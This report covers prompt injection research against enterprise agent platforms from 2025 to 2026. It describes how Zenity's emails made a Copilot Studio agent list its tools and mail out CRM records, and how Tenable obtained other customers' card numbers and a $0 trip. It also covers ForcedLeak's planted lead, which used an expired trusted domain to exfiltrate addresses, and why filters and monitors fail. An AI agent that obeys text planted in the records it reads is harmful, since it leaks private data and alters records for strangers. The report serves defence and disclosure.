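# Prompt injection findings against enterprise agent-building platforms, 2025 to 2026

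## How a business record can become an instruction to an AI agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model, in which the attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. Since early 2025, security firms have demonstrated the attack many times against agent platforms, which companies use to build and configure their own AI agents on top of their business data and tools. In a typical demonstration, the attacker fills in a contact form or opens a support ticket and never uses the agent directly. The agent later reads that entry during ordinary work, and company data then leaves through an email or a web request.

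### Agent platforms and the people who build on them

ServiceNow's *Create an AI agent* (2025) defines an agent as a set of language model instructions and tools that can perform specific tasks. A tool here is any function the surrounding software lets the model call, such as looking up a customer, changing a record or sending an email. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can produce text that triggers actions in other software.

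Three products account for most of the early findings. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, in effect a large database of customers, prospects and deals, and its agent platform, Agentforce, works on top of that database. Salesforce's *How Agentforce Works* describes a service agent that uses past purchases to troubleshoot with a customer, and a sales agent that writes to a new prospect, answers a pricing question and finds a slot in an account executive's calendar. ServiceNow's software handles workplace requests, above all IT and HR tickets. When researchers first tested its agents, the product line was called Now Assist and the builder AI Agent Studio. In May 2026, ServiceNow announced a successor, ServiceNow Otto, that combines Now Assist with two other products (ServiceNow, 2026). ServiceNow now labels the old builder "legacy" (*AI Agent Studio (legacy)*,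 2026). Microsoft Copilot Studio is the most general of the three. Its agents can read mail and SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, and connectors link them to many other companies' systems.

All three vendors sell their agent builders to people who do not program. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview*, customers can create agents by describing what they want in plain language, without data scientists or developers. Salesforce administrators write an agent's jobs, instructions and guardrails the same way, and ServiceNow customers can too. ServiceNow customers can also switch on some of the company's thousands of prebuilt agents, according to the AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*. So the person who decides which mailbox an agent watches and which tables it can read may well be a sales manager who has never had to think about hostile input.

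### One agent run, step by step

In an article on defending Copilot Studio agents, Microsoft (2026) describes a finance agent at a fictional company. The agent monitors a mailbox for invoices, creates invoice records and answers simple questions about payment terms. It has tools for writing to the CRM and sending email, and it can consult a finance policy file.

An agent's run starts with a trigger. In some set-ups the trigger is an event, such as an email arriving. The platform puts the email's details into a message called the trigger payload and passes it to the agent, without an employee having to do anything. In other set-ups the trigger is an employee's request, such as to summarise the morning's new leads.

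The platform then retrieves any other data the task needs. The text of the invoice email came with the trigger, but an agent answering a question about a lead must first fetch the lead's record from the database.

All of this goes into the model's context, the single stretch of text from which the model produces its output. According to Salesforce's *Legacy Guide*, Agentforce first picks a "subagent", a bundle of instructions and permitted actions for one kind of job. It then inserts the subagent's scope, instructions and actions into the prompt beside the user's message and, typically, the last six turns of the conversation. Whatever the agent retrieves goes into the same text. Copilot Studio can mix data with instructions even earlier, in the trigger message. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, when someone adds or changes a database row, the default message contains the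 row's content and a brief instruction to use it.

The model answers with a tool call, which names a tool and the values to fill in, such as an amount and a payee for a new invoice record. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the context, then the model chooses the next step. Microsoft calls the component that plans these steps the orchestrator. The product is attractive because the orchestrator can chain tools and searches freely, so nobody has to foresee every kind of email.

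Finally, the agent produces an output. The finance agent emails a confirmation to the sender. An agent answering an employee's question shows its answer in a chat window, where the employee's browser displays the text and any links and images in it.

Microsoft describes a scenario in which an email that looks like an invoice contains hidden instructions to search the agent's knowledge files for unrelated sensitive information and mail it to the sender. The agent's orchestrator could take this for a valid request, add a knowledge search to its plan, and then email the results. Microsoft wrote this hypothetical scenario to illustrate a Defender product that inspects each tool call before it runs, but in doing so it acknowledges that an outsider's email can change an agent's plan.

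A Copilot Studio agent chooses only among actions that its author has defined, so an attacker's email cannot add a new tool. Microsoft tells customers that agents act only on their author's design and instructions, but this is true only in the sense that the author fixes the list of possible actions. Which actions run, in what order and with what values, depends on everything in the agent's context. Microsoft's security researchers compare the result to running code in a sandbox bounded by the agent's capabilities.

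### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Security writers distinguish two forms of prompt injection. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man defines the direct form as an attacker typing malicious instructions into the chat or input field. In the indirect form, the attacker hides them in content that the model reads later, such as a web page, an email or a ticket. Malicious instructions hidden in a business record are an example of the indirect form.

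The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form ends up inside a database command and the database executes it. Developers can fully prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately so that the database engine never treats a value as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection has no such fix. A language model predicts each token, a word or a piece of one, from all the tokens before it, and the operator's instructions and a stranger's form entry are both part of that one sequence. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate who hides a sentence asking for approval in a CV has put an instruction where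 the developer expected data.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), by the software developer Simon Willison, describes the same mechanism. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" because the attack resembles SQL injection. David C agrees with him about how models work but thinks the analogy is dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a familiar kind of fix.

Vendors lower the odds of a successful attack by training models to rank the operator's instructions above anything that looks like an instruction in the data, marking off the data with special tags, and running a prompt injection filter, a classifier that tries to detect and block malicious instructions. According to David C, these measures cannot give the model a distinction between instructions and data that its design lacks, and a filter that looks for known bad phrases cannot cover every possible rewording.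 Willison adds that models can behave differently from one run to the next, and that a product that stops 95% of attacks would fail by the standards of web security. A model may well ignore a planted instruction most of the time, but an attacker can keep trying if the instruction is submitted through a free web form.

The rules that builders sometimes add to an agent's instructions, such as never to disclose one customer's data to another, don't reliably prevent the problem, because they are just more text in the same context. Salesforce warns its customers that instructions are merged into a prompt, so their effect is not deterministic, and that they do not replace rules in program code. Switching models does not remove the problem either. Pluto Security's 2026 analysis of Copilot Studio found that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI could take part in answering a single message, and all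 of them read one undivided sequence of tokens.

### Three conditions for theft

A model that obeys a stranger does little harm if it knows nothing secret or has no means of passing it on. Willison reduced the danger to three conditions, which he calls the "lethal trifecta":

- the agent reads untrusted content, meaning any text that an attacker can influence;
- it has access to private data;
- it can communicate with the outside in some way that could carry the data off.

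The invoice agent meets all three conditions through its open mailbox, knowledge files and email tool. If any one were missing, the theft would fail. This is a problem for agent platforms because customers buy them for nearly the same combination, since an agent that handles enquiries has to read the enquiry, look up the account and reply.

Vendors have mostly worked on the third condition, which security people call exfiltration. In Willison's survey of earlier cases, from ChatGPT to Slack, nearly every vendor responded promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which left the model as open to planted instructions as before. He also warned that vendors cannot block such routes for people who combine tools themselves, which is what customers of an agent platform do.

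The three conditions describe data theft, but an attacker who wants to change or delete records needs only untrusted content and a tool that can write to those records. Stolen data can also leave by a less obvious route than an email to an outside address. The security firm AppOmni demonstrated second-order prompt injection on ServiceNow, in which stored text redirects one agent and that agent recruits more powerful ones. In that demonstration, the stolen text ended up in the attacker's own support ticket, where the attacker could read it.

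### Records that an attacker can write

An attacker-writable record is a business record whose text an outsider or a low-privileged user can write. Companies create such records deliberately. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns submissions to a public web form into sales-lead records, and Salesforce Ben, a site for Salesforce administrators, lists instant record creation among its benefits. According to Salesforce's *HOW TO* guide on lead generation, the feature can capture up to 500 new leads a day, which makes it tempting to have an agent read them. Two related features, Web-to-Case and Email-to-Case, turn customer complaints into records, and the security firm Zenity showed in August 2025 that these could also carry hidden instructions into Salesforce's AI.

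The table compares the four kinds of record that recur in the disclosures.

| Record | Who can write it | What reads it | Whose permissions the agent uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web lead form (Salesforce) | Anyone on the internet, without an account | An Agentforce agent, when an employee asks about leads or when an event starts the agent | The employee who asks, or a dedicated account if the agent runs on its own |
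| Inbound email (Copilot Studio) | Anyone who knows the address, unless the builder restricts the senders | An agent that starts with each new message | The person who built the agent |
| SharePoint form (Copilot Studio) | Anyone who can reach the form, including outsiders if it is public | An agent that starts with each new entry | The person who built the agent |
| Support ticket (ServiceNow) | Any user who may open a ticket, even one who cannot read other people's | A Now Assist agent, when a support worker or administrator asks it to sort or summarise the ticket | The person who asks, by default, or a special "AI user" account |

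Researchers have attacked agents through all of these channels. ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce that The Hacker News reported in September 2025, entered through a lead form. The Cloud Security Alliance advises builders to specify the exact email addresses that may start an agent, and calls an agent that accepts email from every sender "a recipe for disaster". Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) covers both lead forms and SharePoint forms.

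The credentials in the last column determine how much an attack can yield. According to Microsoft's documentation, event triggers in Copilot Studio run on the credentials of the "maker", the employee who built the agent, and an agent meant to work unattended must use the maker's credentials for its actions too. However, a Microsoft notice reproduced in cloudscout.one's *MC1066888* announced triggers that use each end user's own credentials for June 2025. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, explains in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that an agent can reach whatever its maker can, which is often far more than the agent's users can.

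ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025) states that an agent takes on the roles of whoever starts it, unless the customer assigns it its own account, and that access control lists determine who may start it. This default looks more cautious because it keeps a junior employee from using an administrator's powers by talking to the agent. But a junior employee can still write a ticket and wait for an administrator to have the agent read it. AppOmni points out that the agent then runs with the administrator's privileges, not the ticket author's. Every platform in the table has the same gap, because each checks the identity of the person who built or started the agent, while the attacker is the person who wrote the text it reads.

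### The confused deputy

In computer security, this arrangement has long been called a confused deputy problem, in which someone with lower privileges induces a program with high privileges to use its privileges on their behalf.

Suppose a kitchen equipment wholesaler uses an agent to process applications that new suppliers submit through a public form. For each application, the agent searches the supplier table for duplicates, then emails an acknowledgement to the address on the form. The supplier table also contains the prices the wholesaler pays. A manufacturer applies and, in the company description field, asks for the acknowledgement to include the prices of three competitors. The agent looks them up and sends them. The database checks that the agent is allowed to read the table, and the mail server checks that it is allowed to send mail. The manufacturer has no right to see those prices,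 but neither system checks the manufacturer's rights because both requests come from the agent.

Microsoft describes a version in which an employee edits a SharePoint document that they are allowed to edit. An agent that summarises such documents processes it, opens a file of transactions that the employee cannot open, and tries to email the contents to an outside address. The tool that opens the files uses the signed-in user's identity, so the employee can exploit even an agent that has no special permissions of its own.

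Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it acts. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no dependable record of which words came from whom. He recommends setting limits in ordinary code around the model, and repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have its privileges reduced to that party's level. The rule would have protected the wholesaler, but the agent would have lost access to the supplier table when it opened the form, and could no longer have searched for duplicates unless the wholesaler moved that search into separate software. Much of the later argument between vendors, customers and researchers is about who should accept this kind of lost function or extra work.

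### How an image address carries data out

An agent with no email tool may still be able to leak data through the chat window that displays its answers. Chat interfaces turn markup in the model's output into formatted text, links and images. To show an image, the browser sends a request to the address in the markup, and that address can contain almost any text after the server name. If planted instructions make the model write an image address on the attacker's server and append data such as a list of customers' email addresses, the browser sends the list to that server when it tries to load the image. The attacker can then read the list in the server's log. This works even if no image exists, and the employee doesn't have to click anything.

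Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the technique against Microsoft's Bing chatbot on June 18, 2023, according to a history compiled by Zenity. Web developers' standard countermeasure is a content security policy, an allowlist of the domains from which a browser may load a page's images and other content. Its weakness is that every domain on the list must be trustworthy.

In June 2025, EchoLeak showed that an email could become an instruction to Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's ready-made assistant for office workers. The research group Aim Labs found the vulnerability and had reported it to Microsoft in January. The attackers sent the victim an email whose text, as Willison noted, got past Microsoft's prompt injection filter. Once the email was in Copilot's context, the planted instructions led the model to put sensitive content into an image address. The content security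 policy should have blocked the request for that image, but according to Zenity, the attackers routed it through a Microsoft domain that the policy trusted, and the data reached their server. Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability that allowed exfiltration. A zero-click attack needs no click by the victim, though an employee may still have to use the assistant normally.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers. After ForcedLeak, Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that the Salesforce attack used a subset of EchoLeak's building blocks and that many other agent platforms were susceptible. Later attacks on Microsoft's products also relied on image loading. In May 2026, Willison's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) described an agent that could email its own user without approval. The emails could contain external images, which leaked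 data when the user opened the messages. A month later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that required one click on a link. The attack used Bing's image search as an intermediary, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*.

### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

Many of these flaws have a CVE, a public identifier for a specific software vulnerability, so vendors, customers and researchers know they are discussing the same one. EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711, which combines a year and a serial number.

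Severity has a separate scale, the CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. The SharePoint form flaw in Copilot Studio, CVE-2026-21520, scores 7.5, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists the components of that score. The score is high because an attacker can reach the flaw over the network, the attack is of low complexity and requires neither an account nor any action by a user, and the loss of confidentiality is high. It stays out of the top range because the flaw counts as harmless to the integrity and availability of data. A second, "temporal" score of 6.5 reflects that a fix existed and that working attack code was unproven. Microsoft labeled the flaw "critical", a step above the "high" that 7.5 earns on the CVSS scale.

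A CVSS score rates the flaw in the product and doesn't account for how each company set up its agent. How much an attacker could have taken from a given company depended on what its agent could read and whose credentials it used.

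## Customer-built agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio, 2025

In 2025 two security firms, Zenity and Tenable, built agents in Copilot Studio the way a customer would and then attacked them. Zenity emailed its agent from outside and received customer records from Salesforce in reply. Tenable used the chat window of a travel-booking agent to obtain other customers' card details and to cut the price of a trip to $0. Neither firm tested a real company's agent, so the results don't show how common these mistakes were among companies, but they do show which parts of the exposure came with the platform and which the builder added.

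### Copilot Studio's defaults in 2024

Earlier research had dealt with the simpler problem of who could open an agent at all. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer and a former security architect at Microsoft, presented it at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on August 7, 2024. According to Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024), many bots built with the product were open to the public without a sign-in. A maker could also build a bot that carried the maker's own identity, so a stranger who chatted with it over the internet acted under that identity. In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerabilities*, on Zenity's website, Silberman traced the public access to the default configuration, which required no authentication and let anyone with the link use a new bot. To require a sign-in, a maker had to choose an authentication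 method and also tick a box that made users log in.

Bargury's team searched the web for open bots and found tens of thousands. The abstract of his 2024 Black Hat talk, *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot*, reports that tests of thousands of them revealed sensitive data and corporate credentials. PC Gamer's *Creating your own Microsoft Copilot chatbot is easy* repeats another Zenity estimate, that the average large US enterprise had 3,000 bots, 63% of them discoverable online. That estimate is weaker evidence of danger, because a company may want its customer-service bot to be public and may have given it nothing secret.

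Microsoft changed both defaults. Bargury said that new bots required a sign-in by default after Zenity raised the problem, though PC Gamer notes that the change did not affect existing bots. Microsoft also gave administrators a way to forbid publicly shared bots. Bargury wrote in Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for 15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024) that embedding the maker's credentials had been the default "for many months" and was still a popular option. By the time of his talk, unsafe bots were therefore more often the result of a maker's choice.

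Makers kept that choice unless an administrator removed it. Microsoft's *The Admin Control That Closes the Door Before "Hello"* describes the controls as they stood in June 2026. An administrator could set one of four sign-in policies for an environment, the container in which a company groups its agents and their data. Only the loosest policy allowed agents that anyone could use anonymously. The policies also applied to agents already in use, and an agent that broke the rules stopped responding until its maker corrected it. Companies could therefore block the old bots that the 2024 change had not covered.

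The maker's credentials have proved harder to remove. In a notice reproduced by itelio (2025), Microsoft announced an early August 2025 preview of a control that would let administrators stop makers from letting an agent's tools use their credentials. Makers remained unrestricted by default. Microsoft planned a full release for that autumn, but in July 2026 an entry on its roadmap still listed a block on maker credentials as in development (Microsoft, 2026).

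Requiring users to sign in protects an agent's chat window, but it does not help when an email triggers the agent, because the sender never signs in.

### Zenity's replica of the McKinsey agent

Microsoft announced in October 2024 that Copilot Studio agents would soon be able to start on their own in response to events. It showcased the consulting firm McKinsey, which was piloting an agent to speed up client onboarding. According to Microsoft (2024), the pilot showed that lead time could fall by 90% and administrative work by 30%. In the same announcement, Microsoft told customers that an agent's guardrails came from the instructions, knowledge and actions its maker defined. Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of the product, gave "never send an email to this address" as an example of an instruction, according to ITPro's *Microsoft expands autonomy of Copilot agents ahead of public preview*.

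In the first part of *AgentFlayer*, Zenity Labs' researchers worked from a Microsoft video about the McKinsey agent. The agent monitored an inbox for customer requests. For each request, it looked up the customer's earlier engagements, identified a suitable consultant, and emailed that consultant the request with the relevant background.

The replica did the same job with fewer parts. Any email to the inbox triggered it. A knowledge file of about ten rows listed the support representative for each customer account, a Salesforce tool fetched CRM records, and an email tool forwarded the request to the right representative. The researchers gave the agent detailed instructions and checked that it behaved as intended before they attacked it.

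An outsider who finds such an inbox does not know what is connected to it, so Zenity began by finding out. It emailed the agent instructions to send back the names of its knowledge sources, and the agent did so. In a second, almost identical email, Zenity asked for the agent's tools. The agent listed the Salesforce and email tools, along with UniversalSearchTool, an internal component that Copilot Studio agents use to search their knowledge files.

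The researchers used these names to write precise instructions. In a third email, described in the second part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, they told the agent to include the contents of the knowledge file in its answer, and the whole file arrived in the attacker's inbox a few seconds later. In another email, they told it to fetch customer records with the Salesforce tool and mail them to the sender, and it sent back dozens of complete records. No employee had clicked, approved or opened anything, so this was a zero-click attack.

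Zenity's demonstration extracted only as many records as would fit in one email, although Zenity described the result as the exfiltration of the company's entire CRM. Zenity put the limit for a knowledge file at about 100 rows per run. At that rate, one email would be enough to steal the records of a few valuable accounts, but stealing 50,000 customer records would take about 500 emails, each of which would start a separate run in the agent's activity log. Theft on that scale was possible, but a company would have had some chance of noticing it.

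Zenity also wrote that McKinsey had configured its agent to accept any email. Zenity based this on the public description and did not test McKinsey's system, which may have had protections not covered in the video.

### What came with the platform and what the builder chose

By design, Copilot Studio put the text of the email into the same context as the builder's instructions, and its orchestrator let the model choose the Salesforce query and the recipient of the answer. Event triggers also run on the maker's credentials by design. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* describes a warning, shown to makers before they publish such an agent, that this might let people reach data they aren't authorised to see. The warning refers to "users of an agent", which a maker could easily take to mean colleagues rather than a stranger who writes to the inbox.

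The builder had let anyone send mail to the inbox, connected a tool that could look up any customer, and added an email tool that could write to any address. Restricting who can trigger the agent works for an internal mailbox, but a customer-service inbox also has to accept mail from people the company doesn't know yet.

It would have been easier to limit the email tool. The replica only had to notify the company's own representatives, so it had no need to email outsiders. In its guidance on triggers, Microsoft says makers can fix the value of a tool's input if it is always the same, and can give the agent a Power Automate flow, a workflow of preset steps, as an action. A flow could have taken the representative's address from the account list, so that the model could not choose the recipient. Zenity did not test such a design, but it would have blocked the route through which the stolen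 data left, although the planted instructions could still have made the agent send nonsense to a representative.

Zenity has assigned the blame in two ways. In its research posts, Zenity says that agents are unsafe "even if you build them just right". *Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue*, which advertises a Zenity product that works with Copilot Studio, describes the customer-service agent that the firm showed at Black Hat in August 2025 as "misconfigured". That description is fair to the agent's settings, but a customer who copied a design that Microsoft had promoted could hardly have known that it was misconfigured, and the platform did not require anyone to check. Pluto Security notes that Copilot Studio has no formal review process by default, although anyone with a Power Apps licence can create an agent.

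### Microsoft's response

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on February 21, 2025. Microsoft opened a case a week later, confirmed the behaviour on March 13 and issued a fix on April 24. Zenity tested the fix the next day and found that its emails no longer worked. On April 28, Microsoft awarded the firm $8,000 and rated the flaw critical. The Cloud Security Alliance republished the first part of the account, *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025), on June 26, and the second part appeared on July 7.

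The rating matches Microsoft's published severity scale for AI systems. A prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any interaction by the user. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to important. If the attacker can only influence the model's text output, Microsoft treats it as a content issue. The scale also excludes attacks that only extract an agent's system prompt (its standing instructions). Zenity's two discovery emails revealed similar information about the agent's set-up, so they might not have counted as a vulnerability on their own, even though the later thefts depended on them.

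Microsoft used this scale to rate the flaw by what an attacker could achieve. It paid for the finding and fixed the flaw as a defect in its own product, regardless of the builder's choices.

### How a prompt injection filter works, and how it fails

Microsoft did not tell Zenity what it had changed. Zenity inferred from its own tests that the fix was mainly a prompt injection filter, which now stopped the malicious emails before the agent read them. The timing fits, since Microsoft (2025) announced the general release of built-in protection for Copilot Studio at its Build conference in May. The protection was against "cross-prompt injection attacks", Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection, and came with logs in which administrators could see the attempts.

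This kind of filter is usually a machine learning model. Its developers train it on examples of attacks and harmless text, and it learns to score how closely new text resembles the attacks. If the score passes a threshold, the surrounding software blocks the text. One useful sign of an attack is a command in text that should only contain information. For instance, Microsoft (2026) recommends its filter, Prompt Shields, for finding imperative language in the descriptions of third-party tools.

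Customer email is much harder to filter because customers write to ask for things. A request for the name of the person who handles an account is harmless if it comes from the account's owner, but may be the start of a theft if it comes from a competitor. A classifier that reads only the text cannot distinguish the two requests, which can be worded identically and differ only in who the sender is and what that person is allowed to know.

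The filter's threshold also involves a trade-off between blocking genuine emails and missing attacks. If an inbox receives 1,000 genuine emails a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, ten customers a day get no answer, and the company will want a looser setting. If the looser filter misses one attack in twenty and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 50 differently worded emails has a 92% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that catches one wording tends to catch similar ones. But Zenity's attacker received an emailed answer whenever an attempt succeeded, and could have learned from that which wordings worked.

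Zenity expected rewording to defeat the fix, because an attacker can change the phrasing, tone or language of an instruction, or bury it in a harmless topic. Zenity compared the fix to adding one malware sample to a deny list. That comparison understates what a trained classifier can do, since it can recognise wordings that were not in its training data. Zenity also published no reworded email that got past the new filter, so in July 2025 its claim was a prediction. Later events, including ShareLeak, a 2026 attack on Copilot Studio, gave the prediction some support. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* describes prompt shields that detected exfiltration without blocking it.

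### A sceptical administrator's view

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* gives the view of an experienced Microsoft 365 specialist who sells no defense against the attack. The writer is instinctively suspicious of security firms' reports, seeing them as too often hype meant to enhance the firm's reputation, but took this finding seriously because Microsoft's own security team had done so.

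According to the article, Zenity is right that the fix works against the attack as described but that attackers can find other wordings. The writer was skeptical that companies could catch such thefts afterwards. Microsoft 365 keeps records of Copilot interactions, but an administrator who didn't know what to search for would have to find the one entry in which an agent sent 500 customers' details abroad. The writer also expected little help from other software companies, since they can work only with the data and interfaces that Microsoft gives them.

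Microsoft has since opened one such interface, through which Copilot Studio can submit an agent's planned tool calls to a monitoring system for approval. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, the company's own monitor, Defender, receives the planned search, the results of earlier steps and the context of the email that started the run. Defender can detect when an email about an invoice has led to an unrelated search, which a filter on incoming text cannot do. It can still misjudge whether a planned call is malicious.

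Companies can use another vendor's monitor instead, but Copilot Studio then sends it prompts, chat history and tool inputs, and Microsoft does not let customers choose which of these to share. Zenity, which sells such a monitor, has a commercial interest in warning that built-in protection falls short, though the warning may be correct.

Despite its doubts, Office 365 for IT Pros thought that stopping employees from building agents would be an overreaction. It suggested that companies let only a small group build them and have someone review each agent before publication. Tenable's experiment at the end of the year shows what that reviewer would need to look for.

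### Tenable's travel agent

On December 11, 2025, Tenable published an attack that required no hidden text or email. Researchers Keren Katz and Guy Zetland had built an agent that let a travel company's customers book and change trips by chat. They stored the reservations in a SharePoint file filled with invented names and card numbers. According to Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), the agent could create, fetch and update reservations, and it could look up the prices of extras such as a spa day or a private tour in a knowledge base.

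SecurityBrief UK's *Tenable hack of Copilot AI agent exposes fraud risks* (2025) reports that the agent's instructions required it to verify a customer's identity before sharing any information or changing a booking. This instruction was the only identity check, and no software behind the agent compared the person in the chat with the name on the reservation.

When the researchers asked the agent which actions it could perform, it declined to answer. They then used a variant of a known prompt injection, and the agent listed every action with a description. This was direct prompt injection, and Tenable does not report that any filter intervened.

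Next, they asked for reservations 23 to 25. The agent returned all three, with the customers' card details. Finally, they told it to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, and it did.

| SharePoint action | What the builders wanted it for | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Get item | Showing a customer one reservation | Return any reservation by its number, and run several times for one message |
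| Update item | Changing dates or the number of guests | Change other fields of the reservation too, including the price |

The researchers had avoided SharePoint's "get items" action, which retrieves many records at once, so that a customer would see only one reservation at a time. The action they used instead, "get item", retrieves one record per call, but nothing limited the number of calls. When asked for three reservations, the agent ran the action three times and combined the results in one message.

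Even a strict limit of one record would not have protected anyone's card, because the action did not check whose reservation it was fetching. Anyone who supplied a reservation number got the record, and the numbers were easy to guess. Web developers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, and it is much older than language models. An ordinary booking site avoids it with program code that checks that a reservation belongs to the logged-in user before showing anything. Tenable's agent relied instead on a sentence in its instructions.

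A prompt injection filter could hardly have caught the request for the three reservations. Tenable describes it as "just a straightforward prompt". It contained no attempt to override the agent's instructions, and a travel agency employee might type the same words for legitimate reasons.

News reports disagreed about where the fault lay. Ynet's *Free flights, leaking credit card data* called the flaw a critical vulnerability in Microsoft's platform. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributed it to how the agent interprets natural language, not to the platform's code. Tenable's post mentions no fix by Microsoft, and its advice is for the companies that build agents.

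Petri's explanation accounts for the failed identity check, since a model may not always follow a written rule. It accounts less well for the disclosure of another customer's card number and the free trip. Narrower actions would have prevented both, however the prompt was worded. The builders had stored card numbers with the reservations and had let the update action change the price. The platform supplied general-purpose actions whose names understated what they could do, and it let the orchestrator repeat them freely. According to Tenable, as reported by SecurityBrief UK, staff without technical training may not see which fields their agents can change.

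The experiment shows that such an agent is possible, but Tenable does not report how often its prompts worked or how many real agents resemble this one. A travel company that followed payment card rules might not keep card numbers in SharePoint. The mistake with the price field seems more likely in practice, because a builder who wants to let customers change their dates will naturally connect the update action.

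Tenable advises companies to list every system that an agent can reach, monitor prompts and actions, move sensitive data into separate stores, and restrict changes to particular fields, even if that means restructuring the data. For the travel agent, this would mean keeping card numbers where the agent cannot read them and letting booking software calculate the price from the dates and extras. The lookup would also have to take the customer's identity from a sign-in and return only that customer's reservations, whatever number someone typed into the chat.

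## The expired trusted domain in Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025

ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce Agentforce, relied on a mistake by Salesforce, whereas the Zenity and Tenable attacks exploited weaknesses that the agents' builders could have avoided. Salesforce let its pages load images from a list of trusted domains, and the registration of one had expired. Noma Security, a security firm, bought the domain for $5 and planted text in a sales lead that made an Agentforce agent put other leads' email addresses into a request to that domain.

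Noma posted its findings on September 25, 2025, and *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces the post on a security forum. The attack was a proof of concept in which Noma enabled Web-to-Lead and wrote both the malicious lead and the employee's request that triggered the attack.

### Preparing the lead

Noma first tested whether the agent would stay on topic by asking what colour you get when you mix red and yellow. The agent answered "Orange". A sales agent has no need to answer such questions, and Noma concluded that the agent had too few limits on what it would respond to, which an attacker could exploit.

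The colour question is weak evidence on its own, because the harmful request, for the leads' email addresses, was on topic for a sales agent. A rule limiting the agent to sales matters would have blocked the colour question but might well have allowed the theft.

Noma then looked for a form field that could hold the instructions. A Web-to-Lead form limits the first name and company to 40 characters each, and the last name and email address to 80 each, which Noma judged too short. The Description field, where prospects explain what they want, accepts 42,000 characters, or roughly 7,000 words.

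Noma needed only about 400 characters, so its text would still have fitted if Salesforce had cut the limit to 500. That limit would have been too short for a genuine customer with a complicated enquiry.

Noma planted a numbered list of requests that asked the agent for the number of leads the company had, the answer to the colour question again, and the leads' email addresses in a form that would fit into a web address. The last request was to end the answer with an image whose address contained those email addresses. Noma does not explain why it kept the colour question, but an answer of "orange" would have shown the researchers that the agent was working through their list. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* notes that the list mixed harmless instructions with harmful ones. It also contained no command to ignore earlier instructions, one of the phrases a simple prompt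 injection filter might look for.

### The employee's request

The planted text had no effect until an employee asked the agent about the lead. In Noma's test, the request was to check the lead from Alice Bob, answer their questions, and draft an email to them with the results. The agent fetched the record, which brought the planted text into its context. It then searched the CRM for the leads' email addresses and wrote an answer that ended with the image.

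The wording of the employee's request helped the attack. It told the agent to answer whatever questions the lead contained, so the agent was following its user's instructions as well as the attacker's. A request for a one-line summary of each new lead would have given the planted text less support. Noma describes the employee's request as a standard business request, which is plausible because prospects ask questions and salespeople want help replying. But Noma also calls this wording the "final optimized prompt", and it does not report results for other requests or how often this one succeeded.

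No employee would have wanted a prospect to receive other prospects' email addresses, but the request didn't say so because a human assistant would have known. The agent searched the leads with the employee's permissions, and the software did not check what the prospect, Alice Bob, was allowed to know.

The employee's request also created a second way for the data to leak, which Noma did not pursue. The draft email was supposed to send the results to the person who had filled in the form, who was the attacker. If the agent had included the list of addresses and the employee had sent the draft without reading it closely, the attacker would have received the data without needing an image.

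### Content Security Policy

The agent's answer appeared in a Salesforce web page, so the employee's browser tried to load the image. Salesforce restricted such requests with a content security policy (CSP), an allowlist that a web server sends with a page. The list has separate entries for each type of content, and the browser requests an image only if the server name in the image's address matches an entry for images. Otherwise, an attacker's server receives nothing.

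The policy was the last barrier in this attack. By the time the browser checked it, the model had already followed the planted instructions and the agent had collected the addresses. Noma says exfiltration would have been impossible without a way around the policy.

The list of allowed image sources that Noma published had 22 domain entries. Twelve were for Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat service, and most of the others were for Salesforce's own sites. One entry allowed images from any server under my-salesforce-cms.com. Salesforce had let the domain's registration lapse, and it was for sale again.

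Companies register domain names for a fixed period, usually one or more years, and must renew them. If a company stops paying, someone else can eventually register the name and point it at a different server. The browser can't detect the change because it compares only the text of the name with the text on the list. Encryption doesn't prevent this either, because the new owner can get a valid certificate. The organisations that issue basic certificates check only that the applicant controls the domain.

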